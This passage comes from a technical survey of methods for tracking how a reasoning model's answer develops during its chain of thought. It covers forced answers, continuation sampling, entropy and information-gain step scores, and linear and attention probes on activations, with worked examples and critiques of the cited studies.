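There is also some evidence that forcing distorts the answer little when the model is ready to give one. Zhou and colleagues closed the thinking at 160 points without adding a suffix and let the model write up to 220 tokens. In 69.4 per cent of cases the model gave no boxed answer and tended to go back to reasoning. In the rest, 81.6 per cent of the answers matched the forced one. But the objection is about the majority of cases, where there was no boxed answer to compare.

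The two measurements also stay close once the forced answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues ran four continuations from the point in each of 379 traces where the forced answer was first correct. The continuations reached the correct answer 96.4 per cent of the time, and all four did so at 348 of the points.

### Practical checks

- Use two wordings at every cut, and report how often they agree alongside how often each matches the final answer. Mo and colleagues suggest requiring such agreement before stopping a trace, though they have not tested the rule. Agreement is not proof, since both suffixes can draw out the same placeholder.

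- Read the answers. A letter in reply to an open question is easy to filter out. A 0 that appears before any reasoning and never changes is harder, because it could be a placeholder or the solution to an easy problem. A few continuations from that point should show which.

- Run continuations at a small number of cuts. For the 5,000-token trace in the earlier cost example, 16 continuations at each of 101 cuts would take about 4 million tokens, against 1,515 for forced answering. Sixteen is the number that Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues use. It leaves a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, so an apparent change of leading answer may be noise. With 100 continuations the standard error is at most 5 points.

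- State how a continuation ends. For 12 prefixes that gave a correct forced answer but came from traces that ended wrongly, Zhou and colleagues found that 16 per cent of continuations succeeded under one protocol and 50 per cent under another. The first protocol did not force an answer when the tokens ran out, and 76 per cent of its continuations stopped without one.

- Follow the same traces from start to finish. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, forced-answer accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points in the study by Zhou and colleagues, although the traces that kept running improved by 8.5. The average fell because the easier problems had finished and dropped out.

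- Average the continuation probability of the correct answer over all traces, including those that failed. It should stay level apart from sampling noise. If it climbs, the continuations probably used different settings from the original traces, or some selection by outcome has slipped in.

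## How much does each step contribute to the answer?

An answer trajectory contains a probability for every answer after every step, so each step can be scored by comparing the probabilities before and after it. Researchers use two such scores and often call both "information gain", although a step can score high on one and low on the other. Entropy reduction measures how much more certain the model became, regardless of which answer it favours. Targeted gain measures how much more probable one chosen answer became.

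### Two scores for the same step

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If pᵢ(a) is the probability of answer *a* after step i, the entropy at that point is

Hᵢ = −Σ pᵢ(a) × log pᵢ(a), summing over all answers a.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1.39 when four answers are equally likely. The entropy reduction of step i is Hᵢ₋₁ − Hᵢ. The targeted gain follows a single answer, usually the correct one:

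targeted gain of step i = log pᵢ(a) − log pᵢ₋₁(a).

Suppose a question has three possible answers, of which B is correct, and the model writes two steps.

| | A | B | C | Entropy | Entropy reduction | Targeted gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.030 | | |
| After step 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.394 | +0.64 | −1.79 |
| After step 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.518 | −0.12 | +2.83 |

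Step 1 misleads the model and step 2 corrects the mistake. But entropy reduction scores step 1 as informative and step 2 as slightly harmful, because the model ends up a little less sure of B than it had been of A. Targeted gain correctly scores step 1 as harmful and step 2 as helpful.

Targeted gains add up over a trace, since every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

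(log p₁ − log p₀) + (log p₂ − log p₁) + … + (log pₙ − log pₙ₋₁) = log pₙ − log p₀.

In the example, the targeted gains sum to −1.79 + 2.83 = 1.04, which is log(0.85/0.30). The intermediate terms also cancel when the entropy reductions are added, giving a total of 0.51. Both totals depend only on the first and last distributions, so a trace that went straight from 0.30 to 0.85 would have the same total targeted gain as this one with its wrong turn.

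The logarithm also makes targeted gain very sensitive to small probabilities. A step that raises the correct answer's probability from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent scores 4.6 nats, although the model would still almost never give that answer. A step that raises it from 50 per cent to 99 per cent scores only 0.68 nats. If the probability is estimated from 16 sampled continuations, an answer with a true probability of 1 per cent fails to appear 85 per cent of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers have to substitute some small number, and their choice determines the largest possible gain.

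### Scores from forced answers

*Think or Not?* (2025) calculates both scores from forced answers. Its printed formula for targeted gain has the opposite sign, so a negative value there means that the correct answer became more probable. It treats each paragraph as a step. Open mathematics questions have no list of options, so the method builds one by extending the text token by token along many branches until each candidate answer is complete. It multiplies the token probabilities along each branch and keeps the five most probable answers. It then calculates the entropy over only those five.

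When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model made by Alibaba, reached the correct answer, entropy fell and confidence in the correct option rose over the course of the trace. But these traces started with lower entropy and higher confidence than the failed ones, before the model had written anything. The difference was especially clear on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, two benchmarks that depend on knowledge. So the reasoning steps don't account for all of the difference between successful and failed traces.

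The curves also differed by task. On CommonsenseQA, entropy dropped quickly in the early steps, while on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with two possible answers, it rose first and fell later. With only two answers, rising entropy means the model is giving them more equal probabilities. An early step that removes an unfounded preference therefore gets a negative score, even if removing it was necessary to solve the puzzle.

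*Think or Not?* also uses entropy to decide when to stop reasoning. Averaged over six benchmarks, the rule cut QwQ-32B's token use by about half and raised its accuracy by about 1 per cent. However, replacing a strict threshold with a much looser one lowered accuracy from 99.96 to 71.60 per cent on the ProntoQA puzzles and from 77.14 to 60.00 per cent on MMLU-Pro. CommonsenseQA was much less sensitive to the change, so a level of certainty that was enough for one task made the model stop too early on another.

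### Scores from a second model

A second language model can also read the trace and supply the probabilities. The score then measures how much a step helps the second model predict the answer, which may differ from how much the step helped the model that wrote it.

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023), an early framework for judging reasoning, scores each step by the difference it makes to the log probability of the answer, using models trained to predict the answer with and without that step. The answer used is the one the chain of reasoning reaches, right or wrong, so a step towards a wrong conclusion can score well. Separate measures check whether each step is valid.

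In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) wanted to locate faulty steps without paying people to label them. They fine-tuned a "supervisor" model to predict the correct answer from a trace cut off at any point. A step's score is the rise in the supervisor's log probability for the correct answer when the step is added, averaged over many questions. For an ideal predictor, this average is the mutual information between the step and the correct answer, given what came before. It can't be negative, because extra text never makes the best possible prediction worse on average. A real supervisor is imperfect, so measured scores sometimes fall below zero.

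To find faulty steps from the scores, Ton and colleagues assume that every correct step adds information about the right answer, and that once the model attempts an operation it never learned, no later step adds any. The fault should then be where the information gain drops to about zero.

The paper compares this method with an outcome reward model and Math-Shepherd. An outcome reward model is a classifier that predicts from a partial trace whether the final answer will be right. Math-Shepherd estimates the probability that continuing from the partial trace will lead to the correct answer. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was given two whole numbers below 100,000, x and y, and had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y.

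| Step | Model's accuracy (%) | Information gain | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 80 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.068 |
| 2y | 98 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.059 |
| 3x + 2y | 42 | 0.027 | 0.24 | 0.0007 |

Most mistakes occurred in the final addition, and only information gain drops clearly there, after two good scores. The model tended to fail when one number was large and the other small. A classifier can predict these failures from the question, so its estimate stayed the same throughout. The continuations did badly from the first step for the same reason. Both alternatives measure whether the model will fail, which can be predictable well before it makes the mistake. When Ton and colleagues used the scores to judge individual steps, Math-Shepherd wrongly flagged 86 per cent of the correct steps. Information gain wrongly flagged only 2 per cent, but it missed about half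 of the faulty steps.

The method did less well on more realistic material. The PRM800K dataset contains solutions to competition problems, with each step labelled by people. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for incorrect ones and −0.011 for neutral ones. Incorrect steps scored lower than correct ones, as expected, but they still added some information, which doesn't fit the assumption that no information is added once a step goes wrong. On individual steps, the method caught 84 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the correct steps. The outcome reward model caught 55 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 18 per cent of the correct steps.

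The assumption also rules out recovery, but in the three-answer example, step 2 gains 2.83 nats right after a bad step. Ton and colleagues recognise that reasoning models backtrack, and expect gains to become positive again once the model finds a better path. That is reasonable, but it means a gain near zero marks an unproductive stretch of the trace from which the model may still recover.

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) measures information gain using perplexity. GPT-4o divides the trace into steps, and a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with no further training computes the perplexity of the correct answer given each prefix of the trace. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average surprisal per token, where surprisal is the negative log probability. It is 1 if the model gives every token in the answer a probability of 1, and 4 if it gives each a probability of 1/4. A step's score is how much the perplexity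 falls when that step is added, and a trace's score is the average over its steps.

These falls cancel out like targeted gains, so the score of a trace with n steps is simply

(starting perplexity − final perplexity) / n.

A ten-step trace that takes perplexity from 5 to 1 scores 0.4. Adding ten steps that leave perplexity unchanged halves the score to 0.2. This affects the paper's main finding, that supervised fine-tuning (further training on example solutions) damages reasoning. After fine-tuning, the average score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on medical questions and from 0.13 to 0.09 on mathematics, but accuracy on mathematics rose from 40.5 to 51.9 per cent. The fine-tuned models wrote more redundant steps, which could lower the average even if the useful steps were as good as before.

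Differences in perplexity also depend on the starting perplexity. Scores were around 9 on MedMCQA but between 0.11 and 0.16 on MedQA, so an average over the five medical benchmarks mostly reflects MedMCQA.

None of these scores measures whether a step is true. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* gives examples of a step that relies on a false medical claim but still makes the final answer easier to predict, and an accurate step that doesn't make it any easier. The paper therefore checks facts separately, using GPT-4o to compare the claims in each step with medical textbooks.

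### When does growing certainty mean growing correctness?

Entropy reduction can be measured without knowing the correct answer, unlike targeted gain for the correct answer. This makes it much more useful on new problems, provided that the model's certainty and correctness tend to rise together.

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) considers the steps at a given position that reduce entropy. The assumption holds if their average targeted gain for the correct answer, across many questions and traces, is above zero. Individual steps may still mislead, and the condition doesn't restrict steps that leave entropy unchanged or raise it. The probabilities come from the continuation distribution.

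The proof that the condition can fail uses just two answers and two tokens. At first each answer has a probability of 50 per cent. The model then writes one of the two tokens with equal probability. After one token the correct answer has a probability of 90 per cent, and after the other 10 per cent. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 either way, so the model always becomes more certain. But the targeted gain is log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 in one case and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 in the other, an average of −0.51.

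This is more general than it looks. For a given question, the continuation probability of the correct answer doesn't drift, and its logarithm drops more when the probability falls than it increases when the probability rises by the same amount. The targeted gain, averaged over all possible next steps, is therefore never positive, while expected entropy never rises. So for an individual question, steps that reduce entropy can have a positive average gain only if the other steps have a negative one. Neither rule has to hold for forced answers, because their probabilities do drift.

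Certainty and correctness tend to move together when the correct answer is already ahead. In the coat problem, where the correct answer, B, starts at 90 per cent, the useful opening sentence raises it to 95 and the misleading one lowers it to 70. If we count all wrong answers as one, the useful opening reduces entropy by 0.13 and has a targeted gain of +0.05, while the misleading one increases entropy by 0.29 and has a targeted gain of −0.25. But if the model had started with 90 per cent on a wrong answer, a sentence that raised this to 95 would reduce entropy just as much while making the correct answer less likely. With two answers, a fall in entropy means the correct answer has become more likely only if that answer is in the lead. The assumption may therefore hold for a model just because the model usually favours the right answer.

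Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested the assumption indirectly, because a direct test would take too many continuations. They measured entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer at intervals along each trace, then calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation near +1 means uncertainty falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. If the correlation is negative, the model tends to grow more certain as the correct answer becomes less probable.

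They tested sixteen open models with between 1.5 and 34 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Six of these also have an instruction-tuned version, trained further on examples of good responses. Averaging over the six pairs gives:

| Models | GSM8K (school word problems) | SVAMP (reworded arithmetic) | ARC (school science) | MATH (competition algebra) |
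|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six base models | −0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 | −0.26 |
| The same six after instruction tuning | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The correlation rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but base models differed greatly by family. The base Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.78 on GSM8K, higher than five of the six instruction-tuned models, while the base Gemma-2-2B had −0.53. So a model does not always need instruction tuning for its certainty to track correctness.

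To test the effect of training itself, they fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to GSM8K problems and measured the correlation every 25 training steps. It began below zero, rose steadily and then stayed positive. This is good evidence that supervised training can produce the alignment in a model that lacks it, but it doesn't show how. The model was practising the kind of problem they tested it on, so it presumably also came to favour the right answer more often, which would raise the correlation by itself.

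There is less evidence about reinforcement learning. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues conclude that models optimised for reasoning have the strongest alignment, but only one of the sixteen models is of that kind, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its correlations of 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.59 on SVAMP and 0.78 on ARC are all lower than those of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B.

On MATH, the distilled model had a correlation of −0.77, the lowest in the study. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues attribute weak results on MATH to problems that are too hard for smaller models. For this model, the experimental set-up may explain the result better. The researchers limited each continuation to 600 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often write, and counted any output without a readable answer as a "null" answer. If nearly all the early continuations run out of tokens, the distribution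 starts out concentrated on "no answer", with very low entropy. When some later continuations reach the correct answer within the limit, entropy and the probability of the correct answer rise together, which produces a negative correlation even if the model can solve the problem.

Where the correlation was strongly positive, entropy alone distinguished correct from incorrect traces well before the answer appeared. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* also predicts whether a trace is correct, using the shape of the uncertainty curve, including its slope and how straight it is. Its best AUROC across five models on GSM8K and ProntoQA was 0.807, which means that a randomly chosen correct trace ranked above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That could help to decide which answers to check, but a fair number of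 wrong answers still have curves that look like those of correct ones.

### What an entropy curve leaves out

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, by Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues, proves that an entropy curve does not determine the path behind it. In their example, two traces address a question with two possible answers, and the probability of A stays at 90 per cent throughout one trace while B stays at 90 per cent throughout the other. The entropy is 0.33 nats at every point in both, so the curves are identical even though the traces favour opposite answers. They instead keep the whole continuation distribution, which they estimate every 16 tokens.

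This describes the three-answer example better. The effective number of answers, *e* raised to the entropy, goes from 2.8 to 1.5 and then to 1.7. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, measures how much probability moved between answers. It is 0.40 for step 1 and 0.80 for step 2, so step 2, the correction, moved the most probability even though entropy changed little. The two movements add up to 1.20, but the first and last distributions are only 0.55 apart. Dividing 0.55 by 1.20 gives a directness of 0.46. It would be 1 if no answer's probability had reversed direction.

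They also classify traces by when the correct answer is in the lead, meaning that no other answer has a higher probability.

| Type | Correct answer leads at the start | Correct answer leads at the end | In between | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Yes | Yes | Always leads | Right |
| Detour success | Yes | Yes | Loses the lead for a time | Right |
| Rescue | No | Yes | Takes the lead | Right |
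| Fragile success | Either | No | Any pattern | Right |
| Never discovered | No | No | Never leads | Wrong |
| Escape | Yes | No | Loses the lead | Wrong |
| Failed rescue | No | No | Leads for a time | Wrong |
| Stochastic miss | Either | Yes | Any pattern | Wrong |

The three-answer example is a rescue if the model goes on to answer B. Escapes and failed rescues are the cases where further reasoning led the model away from a correct answer it had been favouring. Researchers often call this overthinking.

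The frequency of each type varied a good deal between models, even those with similar accuracy. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues also paired traces from different models that had nearly matching entropy curves on the same question. These pairs could still differ in which answer led and in their type of success or failure. On all seven of their measures, traces by one model on one task varied more than the averages did between models or tasks. Describing a typical path for a given model would therefore be misleading.

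The most accurate combinations of model and task had narrower distributions, fewer changes in the leading answer and earlier commitment, meaning the point after which one answer stays at or above 80 per cent. Instruction tuning moved models in the same direction. The combinations with the shortest traces had the opposite profile, which Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues present as suited to efficiency. But those traces averaged 56 tokens and only 18.6 per cent of their answers were right, so many were probably failures that ended early.

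Some rescues and escapes would occur however good the reasoning was. If 30 per cent of continuations from the bare question are correct, about 30 per cent of complete traces will be correct too, by definition. If a wrong answer is the most likely one at the start, nearly all of those correct traces will count as rescues. Likewise, a model that starts with 70 per cent on the correct answer will fail about 30 per cent of the time, mostly through escapes. The frequencies of these types therefore partly reflect the starting distribution. Sampling noise also raises them, because it can make a stable trace look like one with a detour.

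Models recover more often from mistakes made early in their reasoning. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines cases in which a model commits to a wrong line of reasoning. Models recovered from about 16 to 20 per cent of such mistakes in the first fifth of a trace, but from 10 to 11 per cent in the last fifth. (The paper calls a recovery an "escape", a term the table uses with the opposite meaning.) *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) describes a similar pattern in how abruptly a model's output distribution changes. Late instability more often precedes a failure than early instability of a similar size, which can precede a correct answer. Two steps with the same score can therefore differ in how likely they are to lead to a correct answer, depending on how much of the trace remains.

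### Why credit for a single step can mislead

Suppose a question asks whether the product of two numbers is positive. One sentence in the model's reasoning gives the sign of the first number, and another gives the sign of the second. With only one sign, the model still assigns each answer a probability of 50%, so whichever sentence comes first has an information gain of zero, and the other has a gain of 0.69 nats. Reversing their order swaps these scores, even though each sentence still gives the same sign.

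The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory, averages each step's contribution over every possible order of the steps. Here it gives each sentence 0.35. But a trace of 20 steps has more than two quintillion orders, and most of them would make no sense as text.

Prasad and colleagues found signs of this dependence between steps in human-written reasoning. In 72.7 per cent of good chains, every step had a positive gain. The figure rose to 87.7 per cent when they measured the gain over each run of two consecutive steps, and to 92.0 per cent for runs of three. More than a quarter of the good chains therefore contained at least one step that seemed useless on its own. Their own rule would give these chains low scores, because it scores a chain by its least informative step.

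Using longer steps is only a partial solution, because it also hides filler. Prasad and colleagues made a second set of chains, padded with a word-for-word repetition. Only 36.4 per cent of the padded chains had a positive gain at every step, but 80.7 per cent had a positive gain over every run of three steps. Measuring over three steps reduced the difference between good and padded chains from 36 percentage points to 11.

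In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested whether token order matters by shuffling all the tokens within each prefix. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between entropy and the surprisal of the correct answer fell from 0.74 to about zero, and three other models had similar results. Prefix length alone therefore doesn't explain the correlation. But shuffling tokens also breaks up words and calculations, so the test doesn't show what would happen if whole sentences were reordered.

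Repetition causes a different problem. If a model solves a problem by algebra and then again by trying out numbers, the algebra gets nearly all the credit and the second method gets almost none, even though the model could have reached the answer without the algebra. The second method is mainly useful as a check, but the score reflects this only when the two methods disagree.

Plans are especially difficult to score. In the earlier problem about the binary digits of 66666, the sentence that proposes converting the number to decimal has a large targeted gain when the probabilities come from continuations. When they come from forced answers, that sentence has zero gain, and the gain appears in the calculations that carry out the plan.

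The long addition gives the opposite result. Its continuation distribution hardly changes, so each column scores almost nothing, whereas forced answers would score the columns higher. A step that scores zero with forced answers may therefore still help later in the trace. When continuations are used instead, a zero means that the step did not change which answer the trace was likely to reach, which is true of filler and also of routine work that the model can't do without.

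## How is the final answer read from a model's activations?

A probe reads the final answer using only the activations that the model produced while writing the trace, whereas forced answers and continuations require the model to write more text after the prefix. Probes differ mainly in how many token positions they use and how much training they need.

### Readouts from one position

The simplest readout is the linear probe. Let h be the activation at one layer and one token position. For a yes-or-no question, the probe computes

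p(yes) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The dot product w · h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. The training data are activations paired with labels, and logistic regression finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable. With four options there are four sets of weights, and softmax turns the four totals into probabilities. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues train such probes on the last token of each text in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), because attention lets that position draw on everything before it. A linear probe can only weight and add the numbers already in the activation, so it can't work out much by itself.

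A difference-of-means direction is even simpler to obtain. Researchers average the activations of the "yes" examples and subtract the average of the "no" examples:

w = mean(h for yes) − mean(h for no).

A new activation counts as a "yes" if w · h is above some threshold, such as the midpoint between the two groups. Logistic regression is often more accurate because it can subtract one number in h from another to cancel noise when the two rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the answer. The difference of means ignores such correlations, but it points from a typical "no" to a typical "yes", so researchers can also add it to the activations to try to change the answer. Cox and colleagues use a probe direction both to decode the answers to yes-or-no questions and to steer them.

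The logit lens needs no training data. A model normally applies its output matrix U only to the top layer, to get the logits for the next token. The logit lens applies U to a middle layer ℓ instead:

p = softmax(h_ℓ U).

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The method assumes that middle layers encode tokens in much the same way as the top layer, which is often untrue. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* calls the method "often brittle" and corrects each layer's activations with a trained matrix and offset before applying U. But both lenses are designed to predict the next token. If the next word in the trace is "the", a good lens will output "the", even if the activation also contains enough information to identify the final answer.

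Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, adapt the lens to predict the final answer. Their "Tele-Lens" computes

h̃ = GELU(h A) B, then p = softmax(h̃ U).

Matrix A compresses the activation to 256 numbers, GELU (a smooth function that suppresses negative values) makes the transformation non-linear, and B expands the result back to the activation's original size. Training changes A and B but leaves U unchanged. The compression keeps the lens small. For a model with 2,560 numbers per activation, A and B together have about 1.3 million weights, while a single full-sized matrix would have 6.6 million.

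They trained one lens per layer on traces from twelve tasks, with up to 4,000 training problems per task. The lens worked best between the middle and the top of the network, so they analysed layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 21 of 28 in a smaller model they had trained on the same tasks. In one task, the model has to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. With one digit left to count, the lens gave the smaller model's final answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. On knowledge questions, the lens could often predict the answer much earlier.

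### Pooling over many positions

An attention probe uses every position in the prefix. Kantamneni and colleagues give it two learned vectors, q and v:

weight of position t: αₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

output = Σₜ αₜ × (v · hₜ).

The vector q determines how much each position counts, and v determines which answer it counts towards. When there are four answer options, the probe has four versions of v and applies softmax to the four outputs.

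Suppose a prefix has four tokens and the probe tests for answer B. The values of q · h are 0, 0, 4 and 0, and the values of v · h are 0.1, 0.1, 3 and 0.1. The third token gets 95 per cent of the weight, so the probe outputs 2.85, which gives B a probability of 0.95. A linear probe that applied v to the last token alone would output 0.1, which gives B a probability of 0.52.

The informative token's weight depends on how many other tokens there are. If it were one of 5,000 and the others still scored 0, it would get only 1 per cent of the weight. It would need a score of about 8.5 instead of 4 to get half. A probe trained only on short prefixes could therefore fail on long ones.

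### Training an attention probe

Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and on GPT-OSS 120B. The procedure was as follows.

1. Run the model on multiple-choice questions and save the activations at every layer and token. They used 5,280 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU.
2. Label each trace with the letter the model finally chose, whether right or wrong.
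3. Sample random prefixes of each trace, all with the same label, so that the probe learns to work at any length.
4. Train a separate probe for each layer.
5. Test the probes on held-out questions, in this case 528 from MMLU-Redux. The split has to be between questions, because two prefixes of the same trace share both text and label.

They also trained linear probes for comparison, and attention probes on random labels.

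| Model and probe | Test questions | Best layer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, attention probe | MMLU-Redux | 32 | 87.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1, linear probe | MMLU-Redux | 32 | 31.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1, attention probe, random labels | MMLU-Redux | 25 | 28.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1, attention probe from MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond | 39 | 67.77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, attention probe from MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond | 16 | 50.74 |

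Boppana and colleagues average accuracy over all token positions for each question, then over the questions, so the 87.98 per cent includes predictions from the beginning of the trace. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. The figures are probably slightly too high, because each is the best result from many layers tested on the same questions.

Attention probes worked from about layer 20 to layer 60 in DeepSeek-R1, improving sharply around layer 20. In GPT-OSS, they worked in roughly the last two thirds of the layers. Results were less regular in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. The best probe reached 55 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 73 per cent for the 32-billion one, but in the 14-billion version most layers' probes failed while a few did well. Boppana and colleagues suspect that training was unstable in the 14-billion version, so a failed probe does not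 show that its layer lacks the information. Han and colleagues also caution that a probe's failure to train is not a null result.

An attention probe could also be working out the answer from the text instead of finding it in the activations. Boppana and colleagues cite the random-label result as evidence against this, but it is weak evidence because random labels contain nothing to learn and would lead to chance accuracy either way. The results by layer are stronger evidence. The lowest layers contain the words of the question and the trace, so a probe that could solve the question from the words should succeed there too. Probes on those layers failed in DeepSeek-R1 but had some success on the first few layers of GPT-OSS, so the evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS.

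A probe is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80 per cent probability are right about 80 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1's best probes came close to this on both benchmarks. The GPT-OSS probe was well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, so a confidence threshold chosen on one benchmark may be too low for another.

The probes weren't trained on GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions are much harder. The drop from 88 to 68 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't necessarily mean that the probe transferred badly. If the model has to work out the answer during the trace, no probe could find it at the beginning, and those early positions lower the average. Fine-tuning on 19 GPQA questions hardly changed the results (67.78 and 50.95 per cent), and Boppana and colleagues conclude that direct transfer is enough. But they used a learning rate of 0.00001, and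 in their own tests, new probes trained at that rate stayed at about 25.5 per cent. A higher rate or more questions might have helped.

### Four different targets

Probes in this literature predict different things. The coat problem from earlier, where the model's final answer is B, shows how their labels differ.

| Step | Forced answer | Option finally chosen | After the last change? | Stage | Written answer correct? |
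|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | No | No guess | None written |
| 1 | B | B | No | No guess | None written |
| 2 | A | B | No | No guess | None written |
| 3 | B | B | Yes | Final guess | None written |
| 4 | B | B | Yes | Final guess | None written |
| 5 | B | B | Yes | Final guess | Yes |

Boppana et al. and Xu et al. use probes to predict **which option the model will eventually choose**. If the model eventually chooses B, the label is B at every step, including steps where the model would have answered A if forced.

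Datta and colleagues train a linear probe on the last token of each sentence. They describe the target as whether the current forced answer equals the final answer, but they label a step positive only if it comes after the last change of answer. Step 1 is therefore labeled negative even though its forced answer is already B, the final answer, because the forced answer then changes to A and back.

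They judge the probe by how well it works as a stopping rule. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-4B, stopping when the probe was confident saved 483 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Stopping at random saved 513 tokens but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. A general probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as the specialised one on these questions. On numerical questions the general probe seemed worse. It saved 861 tokens and lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, while the specialised probe saved 836 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. But the numerical test set appears to have had only 78 questions, so the gap in accuracy amounts to about four answers.

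Scalena and colleagues distinguish three stages in how an answer forms during reasoning. If the model's confidence in its forced answer is no higher than a threshold, the step is a "no-guess". Above the threshold, the step is a "final-guess" if the forced answer matches the final answer and a "mid-guess" if it doesn't. The threshold is halfway between the model's confidence with no trace and with the full trace, which is about 0.8 in the coat example. If the model had favoured A at 95 per cent after step 2, that step would have been a mid-guess.

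Their probe pools the activations at the ends of recent sentences using learned attention weights, then combines the result with the activation at the end of the current sentence. It uses a limited window because pooling the whole prefix would mix early and late reasoning. Late layers worked best, namely the last one in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 and one about 90 per cent of the way up in Qwen3-14B.

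The probe was trained only on competition mathematics but also worked on harder mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. Depending on the model and dataset, it detected the final stage without an earlier false alarm in 69 to 99 per cent of these traces, although the median delay ranged from 3 to 47 per cent of the trace. For Gemma 4 on the original mathematics dataset, the probe missed no traces in the tests used to choose its settings but missed 25 per cent in the main results, and these two figures are hard to reconcile.

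In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe, a small neural network, to predict whether a model's intermediate answers were correct. They split reasoning traces into chunks where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" mark a new attempt. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer in each chunk and compared it with the correct one. The probe made its prediction from the top layer's activation at the end of the chunk. In many cases, the best probe was linear, with no hidden layer.

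The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 for most combinations of the six models and four datasets. It was above 0.9 for one 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, but only 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model on logic questions. Zhang and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the probe's confidence and its accuracy. They describe this error as below 0.1, which is true for 18 of the 24 combinations. The highest was 0.14.

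Transfer was mixed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school word problems had an AUROC of 0.80 on competition mathematics, against 0.84 for one trained on competition mathematics itself. On logic questions, however, it reached only 0.56, close to guessing. A probe trained on logic questions ranked AIME answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its calibration error was 0.31. It could therefore help to choose the more promising of two answers, but its stated confidence would be misleading. (The AIME test set had only 30 problems.)

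They also tried to predict correctness before the model had finished writing the answer. Accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a chunk and peaked at 79 per cent. But about 77 per cent of chunks in this dataset contained a correct answer, so always predicting "correct" would do almost as well as the peak. AUROC, a better measure here, also rose as the answer got closer.

### Why a linear probe can succeed at one target and fail at another

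A linear probe uses the same weights every time, so it only works if the information is encoded in the same way at the chosen position in every trace. Datta and colleagues apply their probe at the ends of sentences, and Zhang and colleagues apply theirs at the ends of complete attempts. The model has just finished a sentence or an attempt at these points, so the activations are more likely to contain a summary of it. Boppana and colleagues test their linear probe at every token, including ones in the middle of a word or a formula. A transformer does not need to copy its preferred answer to each of these positions, because later tokens can use attention to retrieve it from wherever it was computed.

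What the probe is meant to predict also matters. One direction could be enough to detect that the model has finished its work, because that state may look similar in the activations whether the answer is A, B or a long equation. To predict the option, a probe has to detect which letter the model has matched to its conclusion, and the same letter stands for unrelated content in different questions.

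A yes-or-no target can also be easier to predict because there are more indirect clues. In any trace where the answer changes, the steps after the last change come later than the steps before it, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far along the trace is, or by recognising the style of a conclusion. Random stopping doesn't test for this because it ignores position. A rule that uses only the number of steps so far would be a better comparison.

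Boppana and colleagues attribute the failure of their linear probe to the answer not being kept at every token. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because they trained the linear probes with settings tuned for attention probes. The linear probe was only slightly above chance even near the end of the trace, where the text has usually stated the answer, which suggests that poor training was part of the problem. Xu and colleagues could predict the answer from a single position on several tasks. Their lens is non-linear and had more varied training data, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but theirs shows that one position can be enough.

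### Probes and forced answering compared

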